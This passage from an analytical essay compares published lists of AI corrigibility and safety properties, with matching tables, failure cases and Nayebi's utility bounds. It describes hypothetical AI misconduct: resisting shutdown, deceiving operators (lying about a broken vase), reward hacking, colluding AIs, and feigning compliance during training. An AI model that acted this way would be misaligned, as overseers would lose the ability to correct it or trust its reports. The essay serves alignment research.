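| Conservative concepts | – | Same | – | Same | – | Part | 2 | 3 |
| Conservative planning | – | Part | – | – | – | Same | 1 | 2 |
| Robustness to distributional shift | – | Part\* | Same | Part\* | – | – | 1 | 3 |
| Safe exploration | – | – | Same | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Whitelisting | – | Part\* | – | Part\* | – | Same | 1 | 3 |
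| Task identification | – | Same | – | Part\* | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Environmental goals | – | Same | Means | Same | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Avoiding reward hacking | – | Means | Same | Means | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Scalable oversight | – | Part\* | Same | Part\* | Means | – | 1 | 3 |
| Informed oversight | – | Same? | – | Same | Part | Means | 2 | 3 |
| Human imitation | – | Same | – | Same | – | – | 2 | 2 |
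| Predictive models of approval | – | – | Means | Means | Same | – | 1 | 1 |
| Conceptual legibility | – | Same? | – | Means | – | Same | 2 | 2 |
| Functional transparency | – | – | – | – | Same | – | 1 | 1 |
| Operator-looping | – | – | – | – | Part | Same | 1 | 2 |
| Separate questioners | – | – | – | – | Means | Same | 1 | 1 |
| Accepting shutdown and correction | Same | Part\* | – | Part | – | Part\* | 1 | 4 |
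| No incentive to cause shutdown | Same | – | – | Part | – | Part | 1 | 3 |
| Repairing safety measures | Same | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Corrigible subagents and successors | Same | – | – | – | – | Part\* | 1 | 2 |
| Abortable plans | Part\* | Part | – | – | – | Part | 0 | 3 |
| Not deceiving operators | Same | Part\* | – | Part | – | – | 1 | 3 |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Part\* | – | – | Same | – | Part\* | 1 | 3 |
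| Not seeking unneeded resources | – | – | – | Part | Means | – | 0 | 1 |
| Hard problem of corrigibility | – | – | – | Means | – | Same | 1 | 1 |
| No self-modification | – | – | – | – | Part | – | 0 | 1 |
| Development separate from deployment | – | – | – | – | Same | – | 1 | 1 |
| Domaining | – | – | – | – | Part\* | Same | 1 | 2 |
| No collusion | – | – | – | – | Same | – | 1 | 1 |
| Behaviorism | – | – | – | – | – | Same | 1 | 1 |
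| Epistemic-only hypotheticals | – | Same | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Unpersonhood | – | – | – | – | – | Same | 1 | 1 |
| Anti-optimization separation | – | – | – | – | – | Same | 1 | 1 |

The question marks indicate guesses about names that Yudkowsky did not explain. If both guesses are wrong, both counts fall by one for informed oversight and for conceptual legibility. Two items have no row of their own. The table includes "avoiding negative side effects" under low impact, which is a means to it, and Drexler's "human oversight" under the narrower forms of oversight it contains. A few names on the task-AGI list, such as "training protocols", are too vague to match with anything.

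### Strict and loose counts

On the strict count, neither the 2015 desiderata nor the Concrete Problems five share an item with any other list. The task-AGI list and the MIRI eight overlap most. If "online checkability" means informed oversight, they share seven of MIRI's eight topics, all except averting instrumental incentives.

Eighteen properties gain points on the loose count:

| Strict to loose | Properties |
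|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Accepting shutdown and correction |
| 0 to 3 | Abortable plans |
| 1 to 3 | Robustness to distributional shift; whitelisting; scalable oversight; no incentive to cause shutdown; not deceiving operators; averting instrumental incentives |
| 2 to 3 | Ambiguity identification; conservative concepts; informed oversight |
| 1 to 2 | Conservative planning; task identification; operator-looping; corrigible subagents and successors; domaining |
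| 0 to 1 | Not seeking unneeded resources; no self-modification |

The item "accepting shutdown and correction" therefore rises from the large group with one point to sole first place. Low impact and mild optimization keep the same number of points but drop from joint first to joint second. Taskishness, environmental goals, human imitation and conceptual legibility drop from joint third to joint fourteenth.

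The strict count underrates accepting shutdown and correction because only the 2015 list gives it a separate item. The loose count probably overrates it, since a list that includes only a small part of a property still adds a full point. Without the starred cells, accepting shutdown and correction falls to two points, and five properties tie for first with three: low impact, mild optimization, conservative concepts, informed oversight and no incentive to cause shutdown. Low impact and mild optimization score three on every version of the count, so their position depends least on how generously one counts.

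### MIRI's chart of July 2016

MIRI published its own comparison when it announced its eight topics. Its chart pairs four of them with four of the five in Concrete Problems, using "=" for two names for the same concept and "~" for a similarity.

| MIRI topic | Concrete Problems item | Sign in the chart | Verdict under the matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizable environmental goals | Avoiding reward hacking | ~ | Means |
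| Inductive ambiguity identification | Robustness to distributional shift | ~ | Part\* |
| Informed oversight | Scalable oversight | ~ | Neither contains the other |
| Impact measures | Avoiding negative side effects | ~ | Means |

Human imitation, conservative concepts, mild optimization and averting instrumental incentives appear only in the MIRI list of eight, and safe exploration appears only in the Concrete Problems list of five. The remaining items form four matching pairs. Counting each pair as one item gives $8 + 5 - 4 = 9$ distinct items, so the overlap is $4/9$, or about 0.44.

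That figure depends on treating every "~" as a match. The chart uses "=" only to link the new topics with MIRI's 2014 agenda, where impact measures were called "domesticity". If only "=" counts, the overlap between the MIRI eight and the Concrete Problems five is 0 out of 13. If "part" counts and "means" does not, only the second pair counts as a match, and the overlap is $1/12$, or about 0.08. The two groups worried about similar failures but seldom asked for the same behaviour.

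The chart also differs from the paper it accompanied. The chart links scalable oversight only with informed oversight. Taylor and colleagues describe that link too, but they put one part of scalable oversight, knowing when to ask, under ambiguity identification. They give ambiguity identification as an example of specifying values, while the chart lists it under error tolerance. The chart omits corrigibility, which they call a subproblem of averting instrumental incentives. The paper is the better guide where the two disagree, because MIRI referred readers to it for a fuller discussion.

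### The Future of Life Institute's map

Six months later, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, included the same topics in a much larger map, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). Its five main branches are foundations, verification, validation, security and control. The eight MIRI topics and the five from Concrete Problems all fall under either control or validation, which means checking whether a system that meets its formal requirements also behaves well.

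Each of MIRI's four pairs becomes a parent and a child, at one or more removes:

| Broader topic | Narrower topic inside it |
|---|---|
| Impact measures (MIRI) | Avoiding negative side effects (Concrete Problems) |
| Inductive ambiguity identification (MIRI) | Robustness to distributional shift (Concrete Problems) |
| Avoiding reward hacking (Concrete Problems) | Environmental goals (MIRI) |
| Scalable oversight (Concrete Problems) | Informed oversight (MIRI) |

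The map also groups most of the unpaired topics with related ones. Mild optimization and safe exploration join impact measures under "domesticity", a branch of averting instrumental incentives. Human imitation falls under value alignment. Conservative concepts and ambiguity identification belong to a branch on how systems represent the world. Scalable oversight appears twice, once under control and once, for ambiguities only, under ambiguity identification, so the map keeps both links that Taylor and colleagues described.

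Some of the nesting is hard to defend. The map puts distributional shift inside ambiguity identification, although either can occur without the other. It puts safe exploration inside averting instrumental incentives, but an AI learning to fly a helicopter can crash it without seeking resources or resisting its operators. It also puts corrigibility under control, although Taylor and colleagues placed it under a different topic.

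The Future of Life Institute document arranges its topics in a tree, where each topic has only one parent, which may explain why it contains so many cross-references between branches. It also draws heavily on the MIRI agenda and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so it is better evidence of how the topics can fit together than of which topics matter.

### Mergers and splits

| One list joins | Another list separates | Likely reason |
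|---|---|---|
| Conservative concepts and conservative plans, as "conservatism" (task-AGI list) | Whitelisting for boundaries, conservatism for solutions (2022 principles); concepts alone (MIRI eight) | Both reflect a preference for familiar cases, but permitted ingredients can still make a strange burrito. MIRI's question was about classifiers, which do not plan |
| Limits on the task and on the effort it takes, as "taskishness" (2022 principles) | "Bounded tasks" and "bounded resources and time" (services list) | In Drexler's model, a supplier outside the system can set the limits on resources |
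| Shutdown, deception and resource-seeking, as "averting instrumental incentives" (MIRI eight) | Separate requirements for shutdown and deception (2015 desiderata) | MIRI hoped that one method would remove many incentives at once. Soares and colleagues were testing formulas that could meet one condition and fail the next |
| Off-switches for the machine and for its plans (2022 principles) | Separate conditions for the agent and for its subagents (2015 desiderata) | The 2022 text assumes that its engineers have already solved the basic button |
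| When to ask, and how to learn from few answers, as "scalable oversight" (Concrete Problems five) | When to ask, under ambiguity identification (MIRI eight) | Amodei and colleagues started from the cost of human time, Taylor and colleagues from missing information |
| Noticing unfamiliar cases and performing well in them, as "robustness to distributional shift" (Concrete Problems five) | Noticing alone, as ambiguity identification (task-AGI list and MIRI eight) | A cleaning robot has to keep working, whereas MIRI would accept a system that stops and asks |
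| Six sources of failure, as "reward hacking" (Concrete Problems five) | Goals about the world (task-AGI list and MIRI eight) | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" names the failure, and the other two lists name one remedy |
| Participation, guidance and monitoring, as "human oversight" (services list) | "Operator-looping" (2022 principles); "informed oversight" (MIRI eight) | Drexler was describing the roles people play, while the others were designing a machine that people could work with |

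MIRI kept some closely related topics apart on purpose. Its announcement grouped ambiguity identification, human imitation and informed oversight as ways to make a system safer by making it less autonomous. The other five topics were for when people can't oversee the system.

Keeping the topics separate was also a hedge in case some of the problems turned out to be unsolvable. This is a reason not to define a conservative concept as whatever an ambiguity detector classifies as clearly positive. Merging the two topics this way would save work, but a flaw in the detector would then disable both safeguards.

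Merging items under "averting instrumental incentives" is riskier. If no general solution exists, researchers will have to deal with shutdown, deception and resource-seeking one at a time, and the single heading will have made several problems look like one.

### Items found on one list only

Seventeen properties appear in only one list, even under loose matching. Seven of them come from the 2022 principles and five from Drexler's services list. Some add a requirement that the other lists do not cover. Others split a broader idea into finer parts or follow from the purpose of their list.

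| Property | List | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing safety measures | 2015 desiderata | New content | The system has to maintain its own controls as well as obey them |
| Epistemic-only hypotheticals | Task-AGI list | Finer division | It singles out manipulation that starts with an innocent question |
| Safe exploration | Concrete Problems five | New content | It concerns harm done while a system is still learning |
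| Avoiding reward hacking | Concrete Problems five | Purpose | The paper collects kinds of accident, so it names the failure and not a remedy |
| Not seeking unneeded resources | MIRI eight | Finer division | It is one of several instrumental incentives |
| Predictive models of approval | Services list | Finer division | It makes a separate item of a technique for oversight |
| Functional transparency | Services list | Purpose | It suits a system made of opaque parts with known jobs |
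| Development separate from deployment | Services list | Purpose | It assumes that developers release fixed products |
| No self-modification | Services list | Finer division | It follows from keeping development outside the product |
| No collusion | Services list | Purpose | It matters when several systems check one another |
| Bounded utilities and probabilities | 2022 principles | New content | Reward capping resembles the first half, but no other list sets a minimum probability |
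| Myopia | 2022 principles | Finer division | It separates how far ahead a system looks from how long it works |
| Separate questioners | 2022 principles | Finer division | It separates the checker from the planner |
| Behaviorism | 2022 principles | New content | It keeps a whole subject out of the machine's thinking |
| Anti-optimization separation | 2022 principles | New content | It guards against a fault in the machine, such as a cosmic ray that flips the sign of its goal |
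| Hard problem of corrigibility | 2022 principles | Purpose | The text describes it so that builders in a hurry will leave it out |
| Unpersonhood | 2022 principles | Purpose | It makes the rest of the project morally acceptable |

The boundaries between these kinds are blurry. Myopia would count as new content for anyone who thinks bounded time is unrelated to planning ahead. The number of single-list items also depends on how finely one divides the lists. For example, the separate questioner would no longer be a single-list item if it counted as a kind of human oversight.

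Some entries appear only in the 2022 list because of its length, and others because of its purpose. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky described the list as principles for a "Bounded Thing" that would carry out a single task, or kind of task, without destroying the world. Builders with that aim have reason to guard against rare faults, such as a flipped sign, that it would seem absurd to guard against in an office-cleaning robot.

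An item that reflects one list's purpose can still matter elsewhere. Collusion, for instance, is a problem for anyone who uses one AI system to check another, whether or not they accept Drexler's forecast about services.

### Six ways to fail at painting cars pink

Lists can guard against the same failure with different properties, which a comparison by property misses. The table therefore compares the lists by failure, using Yudkowsky's example of an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. For each of six possible failures in carrying out that order, it gives the items that most directly guard against it. Brackets mark items that cover only some cases.

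| Failure | 2015 desiderata | Task-AGI list | Concrete Problems five | MIRI eight | Services list | 2022 principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It paints everything, in case something counts as a car | – | Conservatism; mild optimization | Avoiding negative side effects | Conservative concepts; mild optimization | Bounded resources and time | Whitelisting; mild optimization |
| Its painting machines go on copying themselves | (Obedient subagents) | Safe impact measure | Avoiding negative side effects | Impact measures | (Bounded resources and time) | Low impact; abortability |
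| It shows the camera a picture of pink cars | – | "Look where I'm pointing" | Avoiding reward hacking | Generalizable environmental goals | – | – |
| It refuses to stop when told | Accepting shutdown | (Abortable plans, under the impact measure) | – | Averting instrumental incentives | – | Shutdownability |
| It persuades the operators to approve a bad plan | No manipulation or deception | (Epistemic-only hypotheticals) | – | Averting instrumental incentives | – | (Behaviorism) |
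| It builds a second AI that paints without limit | Corrigible successors | Mild optimization | – | Averting instrumental incentives | Development separate from deployment | Off-switches in whatever it builds |

The second row has brackets for two reasons. The 2015 condition works only if somebody presses the button and the painting machines can obey it, and a limit on resources works only if the machines cannot gather their own materials. Mild optimization appears in the last row of the task-AGI column because a mild system must not hand its work to a stronger optimizer.

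The task-AGI list and the MIRI eight each have at least one item against every one of the six failures. The 2022 principles have no item against the fooled camera, because they take the goal as given. The Concrete Problems five cover the first three failures, and the 2015 desiderata cover the last three and part of the second. These two lists share no property in the full table, even on the loose count, but together they address all six failures, so they are a reasonable choice for a reader who wants broad coverage from two short lists.

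MIRI's list covers all six failures, but this is less impressive than it looks because three of them are covered by a single entry, averting instrumental incentives, which is an open research question. An entry in the table shows only that someone thought of a failure, and preventing it would take further work.

The test also favours the task-AGI list, because all six failures come from the page that contains it or closely resemble examples there. Different failures would favour other lists. Suppose the machine learns to spray by trial and error and covers the first thousand windscreens with paint. Safe exploration is the item aimed most directly at that mistake, and only the Concrete Problems list includes it. Or suppose a second AI inspects the cars and doesn't report the ones the first AI missed, expecting the first AI to do the same for it. Only Drexler's list has an item against this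 kind of collusion.

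## Whether agreement among the lists is evidence

When several people list the same safety property, their agreement is stronger evidence that the property matters if they chose it independently. Suppose a property worth having has a 60% chance of appearing on a competent researcher's list, and one not worth having has a 20% chance. One appearance then favours the property being worth having by 3 to 1, and appearances on three independent lists favour it by $3^3 = 27$ to 1. If the second and third authors copied the first, the three appearances together still favour it by only 3 to 1.

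The six lists fall between these extremes. Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote four of them. Paul Christiano co-wrote Concrete Problems and contributed early ideas to the MIRI eight. Drexler's list has the weakest visible ties to the rest.

### Counting authors instead of lists

One way to correct for shared authorship is to treat Yudkowsky's four lists as one group, and Concrete Problems and Drexler's services list as one group each. A property then counts as shared only if at least two of the three groups include it.

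| Counting rule | Properties on two or more lists | Properties in two or more author groups |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: "same" only | 9 | 1 |
| Loose, without partial overlaps ("part\*") | 15 | 3 |
| Loose | 22 | 7 |

Only taskishness passes the strict count. The middle row adds informed oversight and operator-looping, both matched to Drexler's "human oversight". The full loose count also adds ambiguity identification, robustness to distributional shift, scalable oversight and domaining. No property appears in all three groups under any of these rules.

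Low impact and mild optimization appeared most consistently when each list counted separately, but only one group lists them. Low impact has some support outside that group, since Amodei and colleagues proposed an impact penalty as a way to avoid side effects. If ways of achieving a property count too, scalable oversight and predictive models of approval appear in all three groups. Both address the shortage of human judgement, which is a problem for a cleaning robot as much as for a superintelligence.

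Christiano's role is a reason to also put Concrete Problems in Yudkowsky's group. Four properties then remain on the loose count: taskishness, informed oversight, operator-looping and domaining. The case for taskishness is the most convincing because Yudkowsky and Drexler arrived at it through different arguments. Yudkowsky wanted a goal that a system could finish, while Drexler was describing how customers buy services and saw bounded jobs as the normal result.

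This recount is probably too harsh. Yudkowsky had six co-authors (Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong, Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch), and their work was not just a copy of his. Taylor, for example, devised quantilization. Yudkowsky also had six years to change his mind between his 2016 and 2022 lists. He kept low impact and mild optimization, which is weak evidence for them. He omitted human imitation and environmental goals in 2022, but that is even weaker evidence against them because the later list had a different purpose.

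### The challenge of June 2022

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, and the top-rated comment claimed that many other people could have written it. As a test, he invited readers to write a better list of corrigibility principles before he published his own 2022 list, which he had drafted in an afternoon. He doubted that such tests persuade anyone and admitted that he would fail many that other people might set.

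People who answered Yudkowsky's challenge before he published his own list could not have copied it, but their answers were not independent of him. He gave low impact, shutdownability, myopia and quantilization as examples in the challenge. Some of the principles had also been in his published writing for years, and a commenter quoted his old definition of a task AGI for anyone taking part.

Jan Kulveit wrote fifteen items in about 40 minutes. Another commenter spent an hour or two on a list built around *locality*, meaning that the system affects, reasons about and optimises only a limited region of space and time. The table compares both with Yudkowsky's list.

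| 2022 principle | Kulveit's list | Locality list |
|---|---|---|
| Taskishness | – | Same |
| Mild optimization | Part, as satisficing | Same |
| Low impact | Part, as a penalty on influence over distant places | Part, as no impact outside the region |
| Myopia | Same | Part, as no optimising beyond the region |
| Separate superior questioners | Part, as red-teaming of plans | – |
| Conservatism | – | Part, as keeping the world within familiar conditions |
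| Conceptual legibility | Part, as readable messages between modules | Same |
| Operator-looping | – | Part, as people checking the plans |
| Shutdownability/abortability | – | Part, as not avoiding shutdown |
| Behaviorism | – | Same |
| Domaining | – | Part, as no more modelling than necessary |
| Unpersonhood; bounded utilities and log-probabilities; whitelisting; anti-optimization separation; the hard problem | – | – |

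Mild optimization, low impact, myopia and conceptual legibility appear in some form on all three lists. The challenge had already named low impact and myopia, and it had also named quantilization, which is a form of mild optimization, so conceptual legibility is the only one of the four that appeared without a prompt.

The match on behaviorism is more surprising. The locality list includes a rule that the system should avoid reasoning about its user, other humans and other powerful agents. Its author gave a reason that Yudkowsky's text lacks. If the system does not model people, people have to check its plans, so the plans must be readable. But Yudkowsky's idea of a behaviorist genie was several years old by then, so this may not be a separate discovery either.

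Another commenter wrote a reply before reading the other comments, under headings such as myopia, non-maximizing and human imitation, and called most of its points obviously unoriginal. Independent answers are hard to get because people who have read the same literature can agree without seeing one another's answers.

The replies also contain ideas that Yudkowsky left out. Kulveit suggested trip wires, fast external watchdogs and an AI whose final goal is to stop existing. Amodei and colleagues had proposed trip wires in 2016, and Goldstein and Robinson developed a version of the last idea in 2024. The locality list begins with error handling. The system should stop at any sign of a problem and explain loudly what went wrong. Its author warned that designers who keep revising a system until the errors disappear may select for hidden failures.

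The two lists also conflict. Kulveit included a model of human approval and a separate system that translates the AI's reasoning for people. The locality list had left out warnings against doing stupid things, and its examples of these were optimising for human approval and handing interpretation to another AI.

Yudkowsky claimed that, as far as he knew, he had invented every principle of this kind except quantilization and myopia. This gives him too much credit in places. Nayebi, for example, traces utility indifference to work by Armstrong in 2010. Other people's agreement with Yudkowsky is weaker evidence the more of these ideas he originated.

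### Objections to making a list

Christiano also replied to the challenge but declined to write a list. He thought a list of principles was at the wrong level of abstraction and did not see how anyone would use entries like "shuts down when asked". He preferred to ask what makes a system corrigible, either in how people produce it or how it operates.

His example was an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. The ratings here are invented.

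| What the AI does | Owner's rating |
|---|---|
| Reports the broken vase | 9 |
| Clears up without mentioning it | 6 |
| Makes a weak attempt to hide it | 2 |
| Buys an identical vase and lies successfully | 10 |

The owner would hate the last option but never finds out. Ratings are therefore high at both the honest and the deceptive end and low between them, because a small deception usually fails and annoys the owner. Christiano saw the same pattern in shutdown and in attempts to read an AI's thoughts. He called the distinction between the two ends "crisp" because it does not depend on exactly where anyone draws the line. He did not think the dip in ratings would reliably keep a system at the honest end.

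One commenter tried to connect this picture with Yudkowsky's list. On that reading, a useful principle is one that designers can build into a system to make it harder to leave the honest end or reach the deceptive end. Low impact qualifies because replacing the vase and maintaining the lie usually changes more of the world than admitting the accident. The reading excludes "Does not hypnotise its operators" because it describes a good system without helping anyone build one.

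Christiano's objection is therefore strongest against lists of behaviours, such as the four general requirements of 2015. It is weaker against most of the 2022 list, where entries like operator-looping are instructions for builders.

The locality list's author raised a different problem. Some principles that guide human designers would be dangerous as targets for the system to pursue while it runs. Designers who want errors to be visible can write software that reports each one, but a system that earns points for reporting errors can earn more by making more of them. Similarly, a system that earns points for making its operators feel that they understand it can earn those points without being legible.

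Principles can also conflict. A system cannot be sure of avoiding accidental effects outside its region without reasoning about what lies outside it. The locality list recommends choosing problems where this conflict doesn't arise, and raising an error when it does.

### Safeguards that cover for one another

The best argument for listing several properties is that builders will get some of them wrong. In *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, several principles should each be enough to stop the threat from hostile aliens, and behaviorism is another layer of protection. Anti-optimization separation is a backup in case either the attempt at behaviorism or the protection against a flipped sign fails.

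If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail at once only $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ of the time. If there is also a 5% chance of a shared fault that disables all of them, such as a wrong concept of who the operators are, the chance of total failure rises to $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001$, or about 5.1%. Adding a fourth safeguard vulnerable to the same fault would barely change this. A long list gives much better protection if its items rely on different mechanisms, but the number of items does not show whether they do.

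### Harms's single target

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, rejects the piecemeal approach. In a 2024 series of posts that opens with *0. CAST* ("corrigibility as singular target"), he proposed training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. His corrigible agent treats itself as a flawed tool and tries to keep its *principal*, the person or group it answers to, able to correct its flaws and mistakes. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes the idea for foundation models, the large general models behind current AI products.

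Harms illustrated the concept with 39 short stories in which an agent called Cora serves a man called Prince. Cora blows out a candle in an empty room because Prince can relight it but cannot restore burnt wax. She draws cats when he asks but does not build a factory to draw more, and she shuts herself down if he dies.

Most of the familiar properties reappear in these stories, including low impact, mild optimization, honesty, obedience to the stop button and corrigible subagents. Harms presents them as consequences of one goal. He compares building them separately to making an animal by crafting each organ and then joining them. A half-finished animal is dead, and an AI with only some of the properties may likewise fail, but that is little evidence about whether an AI with all of them would work.

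A reader preferred to start with a few core requirements, such as shutdown, and add others as gaps appeared. Harms replied that an AI trained first to value being shut down might only imitate the properties added later. It could appear non-manipulative during training to protect its original goal, then manipulate people once it was safe to do so. This is a risk if the first stage produces a capable agent with a fixed goal. It is less of a problem for safeguards outside the agent's goals, such as using separate instances for separate stages.

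Harms also reviewed the 2022 principles one by one, and his disagreements are more informative than his agreements. He thought behaviorism would probably make corrigibility impossible, because an agent has to model its principal to tell an order to shut down from a remark about shutting down. He did not want every task to be bounded, since an agent could safely guard a tomb indefinitely. He doubted the minimum-probability principle and worried that separate questioners might miss dangers that only a combined system could see. In one of his stories, myopia is a drawback because Cora does each chore for Prince without noticing that he has stopped exercising.

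His list includes several things that the earlier ones lack. Cora looks for her own flaws without being asked, and she has rules for serving two principals who disagree. She also has no morals of her own. When Prince orders her to kill a burglar, she warns him that he can't undo it, suggests disabling the man instead, and then obeys.

In *0. CAST*, Harms wrote that much of his optimism came from noticing that other researchers' ideas converged with his. He also wrote that Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Turner had heavily influenced his thinking, so much of this convergence comes from their influence. He acknowledged, for example, that he had forgotten conceptual legibility, found it on Yudkowsky's list and took it. His approval of the items after close reading is still some evidence for them, but weaker than if he had reached them independently.

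Experiments could provide better evidence than further agreement, but few have been done. Wilbin, who interviewed Harms in October 2025, reports that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility. Harms called his own proposal extremely dangerous and thought slowing AI development would be wiser.

### Nayebi's five ranked terms

Nayebi took a mathematical route. In his basic game, an assistant can act at once and disable its off-switch, wait for a human to approve the action, or turn itself off. It maximises

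$$U_A = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i U_i, \qquad \alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4 > \alpha_5 > 0$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ have to differ by enough that success at the task can never outweigh a breach of safety. The weights in this table are an invented example. They satisfy his conditions if task scores run from −1 to 1 and any action with an impact loses at least half a point on the fourth term.

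| Term | What it rewards | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U_1$: deference | Waiting for approval | −1 to 1 | 10 |
| $U_2$: switch access | Leaving the off-switch as likely to work as if the assistant had done nothing | −1 to 0 | 8 |
| $U_3$: truthfulness | Making only true statements | −1 or 1 | 6 |
| $U_4$: low impact | Preserving the ability to pursue other goals, a version of attainable utility preservation | −1 to 0 | 5 |
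| $U_5$: task | Doing the job | −1 to 1 | 1 |

An assistant that acts without approval loses $2 \times 10 = 20$ points on deference. Even if acting improved truthfulness, impact and the task by the largest possible amounts, the assistant would gain only $12 + 5 + 2 = 19$ points, so it waits.

Nayebi proved that the best policy in this one-round game meets the 2015 conditions, apart from the one on subagents, which needs more rounds. The objective partly guarantees this result, because its largest term directly rewards waiting. The more useful theorem allows for errors in the learned utilities and in planning. If $\varepsilon$ combines these errors, the chance of a breach is at most $C\varepsilon$, where $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights. For the weights above, $C = 3.2$, so if $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chance of a breach is at most 3.2%.

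The guarantee for several rounds is much weaker than it first appears. It requires the safety margins to exceed

$$\frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $B_{\max}$ is the largest total score, here 30. The smallest margin in the example is 0.5, so $\gamma$ has to be below $1/121$. Other weights do not help much. One of the margins is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is always larger than $4\alpha_4$, so $\gamma$ must be below $1/9$. The theorem therefore covers only an assistant that cares very little about the next round.

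The bound also grows with the number of rounds $T$, by a factor of $1 + 1/\gamma + \dots + 1/\gamma^{T-1}$. When $\gamma$ is below $1/9$, that factor exceeds 435 million for ten rounds. Unless the errors are tiny, the bound soon exceeds 100% and no longer provides any guarantee.

Nayebi also considered an agent that hackers have altered. No algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible. He does not present the design as a ready-made solution for current language models.

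### Which properties return

| Property | Harms | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting shutdown | Same | Same |
| Corrigible subagents | Same | Same; subagents inherit the five terms |
| Not deceiving operators | Same | Part; a true but misleading statement passes the truthfulness term |
| Low impact | Same | Same |
| Mild optimization | Same | Absent |
| Ambiguity identification | Same, as asking what an unclear order means | Absent |
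| Conceptual legibility | Same | Absent |
| Taskishness | Absent as a requirement; local scope does part of the work | Absent |
| Behaviorism | Absent; Harms argues against it | Absent |

The first four properties appear again in both designs, but they can be traced to earlier work. Nayebi restates the five shutdown conditions of Soares and colleagues and adapts the impact measure of Turner and colleagues. Harms acknowledges both Fallenstein and Turner as influences. Neither design requires taskishness, the only property that remained after the strict count by author.

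Nayebi's omission of mild optimization matters more than one missing row suggests. His assistant still maximises its task score within the limits set by the other terms, and he relies on the impact term to catch statements that are true but misleading. The harder the assistant searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find misleading statements that the impact term fails to measure.
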